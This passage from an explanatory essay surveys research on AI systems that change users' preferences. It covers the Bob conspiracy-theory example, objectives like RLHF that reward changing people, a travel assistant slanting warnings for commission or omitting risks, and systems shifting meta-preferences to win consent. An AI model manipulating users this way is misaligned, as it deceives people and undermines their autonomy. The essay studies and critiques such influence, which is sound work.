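Camara and colleagues propose adding a bet in which each person, before bidding, predicts the average of the other bids and earns a bonus for accuracy. In the example, someone who gets a positive result and then finds that she dislikes the service knows that the quiz was bad, which helps her predict the other bids. A large enough bonus makes finding out worth the effort. They suggest a similar bonus for voters, who otherwise have little reason to study an issue because one vote rarely decides the result.

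With enough people and large enough bonuses, the procedure has at least one equilibrium in which the average bid matches the true average value. In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. In the other equilibria, the estimate is at least as good as the researcher's best guess without asking anyone. But Camara and colleagues prove that no procedure can guarantee even this for many other quantities, such as how many people would buy at a given price.

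The bonuses may also have to be extremely large, and the procedure estimates a group's average rather than what one person wants. If an assistant has only one user, she has no other bids to predict. The assistant can more easily reduce the effort she needs by explaining the options, but then it has to choose what to explain.

### Preferences that a system can change

An explanation may change what someone believes, what she wants, or both. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) represents a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions as a mental state, θ. This state can change over time, and the system's actions can affect it. The reward for an action, R_θ, therefore depends on which mental state is used to evaluate it.

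Their main example is Bob, who can be in a natural state or an influenced one. At each step the system either shows him conspiracy theories, which puts him in the influenced state, or does nothing, which returns him to the natural one. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100. In his influenced state he rates it at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, three steps of conspiracy theories score as follows:

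| Preferences that judge each step | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial preferences | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| His preferences at the time | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| His final preferences | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |

A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment should turn him into a conspiracy theorist, while one that follows his initial preferences should leave him alone.

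The second answer sounds better, but its results depend on Bob's initial preferences. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, a system that follows those preferences will keep him one, and will draw him back if he loses interest. Following initial preferences can also make people miserable. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

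We can't tell from the numbers alone which preferences should count. The same table could describe a man who dreads exercise until a fitness app gets him started, and in that case many people would favor his later preferences. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by changing the story while keeping the mathematics the same.

They compare eight objectives that a designer might choose:

| What the system maximises | Main problem |
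|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment | It may pay to change people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Satisfaction judged by final preferences | Any influence is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
| Satisfaction judged by initial preferences | It can lock people into views they would have outgrown |
| Satisfaction judged by the preferences people would have had without the system | It can't help them improve on those preferences, and may still influence them badly |
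| Satisfaction at each moment, with no change allowed in how preferences develop | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
| Satisfaction at the next step only | It can still favour clickbait, which pleases now and disappoints later |
| Satisfaction judged by one set of "correct" preferences | Somebody has to decide which preferences are correct |
| An outcome at least as good as doing nothing under every preference the person could come to have | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

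By their reading, standard RLHF resembles the second objective, because people rate a reply after it has had its effect on them.

The last objective is their own proposal. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every reachable θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged from state θ. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that no other passing policy improves on for some states without making it worse for others.

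Doing nothing is the only option that passes for Bob, because in his natural state he objects to every conspiracy theory. The table reflects a general dilemma. If one state's judgment can override the others, the system may serve that state at the others' expense, but if every state has a veto, the system can do very little for anyone whose possible selves disagree.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the last objective will often recommend inaction. This is fair when a person's possible selves conflict, but when they all agree that some action is better than inaction, the objective does choose such an action. Carroll and colleagues are also less pessimistic than their table suggests, and point out that people usually help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

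### A warning before the question

Suppose that before the travel assistant asks a user whether she wants the £90 flight or the £210 one, it explains that one traveller in 20 misses the connection on the cheaper flight and spends the night at an airport. The £210 flight's shorter journey is worth £100 to her, and she would pay £600 to avoid a night like that.

| What she believes about the connection | Extra cost of the direct flight | Value of the time saved | Value of avoiding the risk | Better ticket for her |
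|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no risk | £120 | £100 | £0 | The £90 flight, by £20 |
| One traveller in 20 misses it | £120 | £100 | £30 | The £210 flight, by £10 |

The warning changes her answer, and in Carroll and colleagues' model it also changes θ, since θ includes her beliefs. If she judges the tickets in each state by what she believes in that state, her uninformed self objects to the direct flight. The test of unambiguous desirability would then forbid the warning for the same reason that it protects Bob.

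But if we use her preferences in either state to judge what actually happens to her, including the possible night at the airport, the warning helps. She has always disliked being stranded and only lacked a fact. Designers can therefore permit a lot of useful information if they separate beliefs from preferences, although this is harder if the warning also makes her a more anxious traveller.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

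Definitions of manipulation usually contrast it with honest argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, but notes that researchers disagree about how to distinguish it from legitimate influence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four elements in the competing definitions, and each gives a different view of the warning.

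The first is incentive. If the assistant earns a commission on the direct flight, it gains by warning her about the connection. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an AI agent tells someone to stand up either because her vital signs suggest a health risk or mainly to satisfy her insurer. Yet the warning about the connection is equally true and useful whether or not the assistant earns a commission. A maths tutor that earns rewards when its students improve also has an incentive to change their minds, and would be useless without one. An incentive is therefore more a reason to check the assistant's behaviour than proof of manipulation.

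Intent is closer to what people usually mean by manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say that a system intends an effect if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. They acknowledge that nobody agrees on how to measure this. A developer could run a rough test by moving the commission to the cheaper flight. If the assistant then stopped warning about the connection, it was probably using the warning to sell tickets.

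Some definitions of manipulation require intent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), for example, limits the term to influence that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. That definition could exclude alarming warnings that an assistant gives only because users rated such warnings highly in training. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the same difficulty by asking how to judge influence that no human intended.

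The test of covertness is whether she knows how the assistant is trying to influence her. If she knows and meaningfully agrees, Carroll, Chan and colleagues call it persuasion, and if she knows but doesn't agree, they call it coercion. She can see the warning, but she may not know about the commission, or that the assistant left out the direct flight's record of cancellations. It is unclear how much she must know for the influence not to be covert. The assistant could easily tell her about the commission, though it couldn't tell her everything about how it works.

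A warning harms her if she would have been better off without it. At these prices, the accurate warning is worth £10 to her on average. Suppose instead that the direct flight costs £260 and the assistant truthfully describes one traveller's miserable night at the airport. If the story leads her to think that one person in five misses the connection, she would pay for the direct flight, although the cheaper one is better for her by £40. In a similar example from Carroll, Chan and colleagues, someone manipulates another person with a true statement, mentioning recent plane crashes to keep them off a plane.

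The calculation is possible only because the example assigns a value to her time and to a bad night. When an assistant influences someone's politics or choice of career, people will disagree about whether the change was harmful. A more practical test is probably whether her estimate of the risk moved closer to one in 20.

### Asking people how they want to change

Another approach leaves the judgment to the user. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that a system can't tell welcome influence from unwelcome influence unless it knows what people think of their own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish she didn't. One of the researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, and might be grateful to a recipe app that changed his taste.

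People also care how their preferences change. They may be happy to develop a taste through experience but object if a company instils the same taste without their permission. Ashton and Franklin think this can be manipulation even when people know it is happening, so they would not think it enough to disclose the commission. They suggest that a system should predict how a recommendation would change a user and ask for her consent first, much as film classifications warn viewers about what they will see.

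The travel assistant could ask, "Would you like to know what can go wrong with each flight?" Many users would say yes, and someone who worries about travel could ask for only the figures, without the stories. Agreeing to hear about risks would not mean agreeing to an account that mentioned only the cheaper flight's risks.

But this is also a preference query, so the assistant could slant it like any other. Asking it also gives away some of the information, because the user will suspect that something can go wrong. More seriously, Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a system could first change what people think of their preferences and then get their sincere consent to the rest. They expect these higher-level preferences to be more stable than ordinary ones, but they don't know how easily a system could shift them.

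### Limits on change over time

The tests so far consider one warning at a time. An assistant that plans someone's travel for years might give her a hundred accurate warnings, after which she refuses to consider any flight with a connection. Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems can't avoid shaping preferences and that developers should control how preferences change over the whole period. They propose five constraints:

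- The system should not set people's immediate wants against their long-term values.
- People should endorse the overall course of events when they look back on it.
- Preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone.
- People's factual errors should not grow.
- When the system is unsure what someone wants, it should keep her options open.

The third constraint compares a person's expected preferences under the system with her expected preferences under some baseline. If Δ(t) is the distance between them at time t, the system must satisfy

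Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B,

where δ limits the gap at any one time and B limits the total over the whole period.

The single warning passes the factual test because it corrects her estimate of the risk. Whether it passes the limits on influence depends on the baseline. The warning may count as a large change compared with a table of fares that leaves out connection times, but hardly any change compared with a good travel agent, who would have mentioned the connection anyway. For education, Kanwal and Tran similarly suggest comparing an AI system with a human tutor.

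The limits also have to make up for a weakness in the second constraint. Once Bob had become a conspiracy theorist, he would endorse his conversion, so a person's endorsement in hindsight offers little protection against a system that has changed that person. But Kanwal and Tran don't give values for δ or B, and they leave open how to measure the distance between two sets of preferences.

A developer could start by giving a random group of users a plainer version of the assistant for several months. A separate system would then ask both these users and those with the regular version to choose between the same flights. The difference between the two groups' answers would give a rough estimate of the assistant's cumulative influence, but would not show whether users welcomed it. A user who had asked the assistant to help her overcome a fear of flying would want more influence than a limit designed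 for everyone else would allow, so the developer would also have to ask what kinds of change each user wanted.
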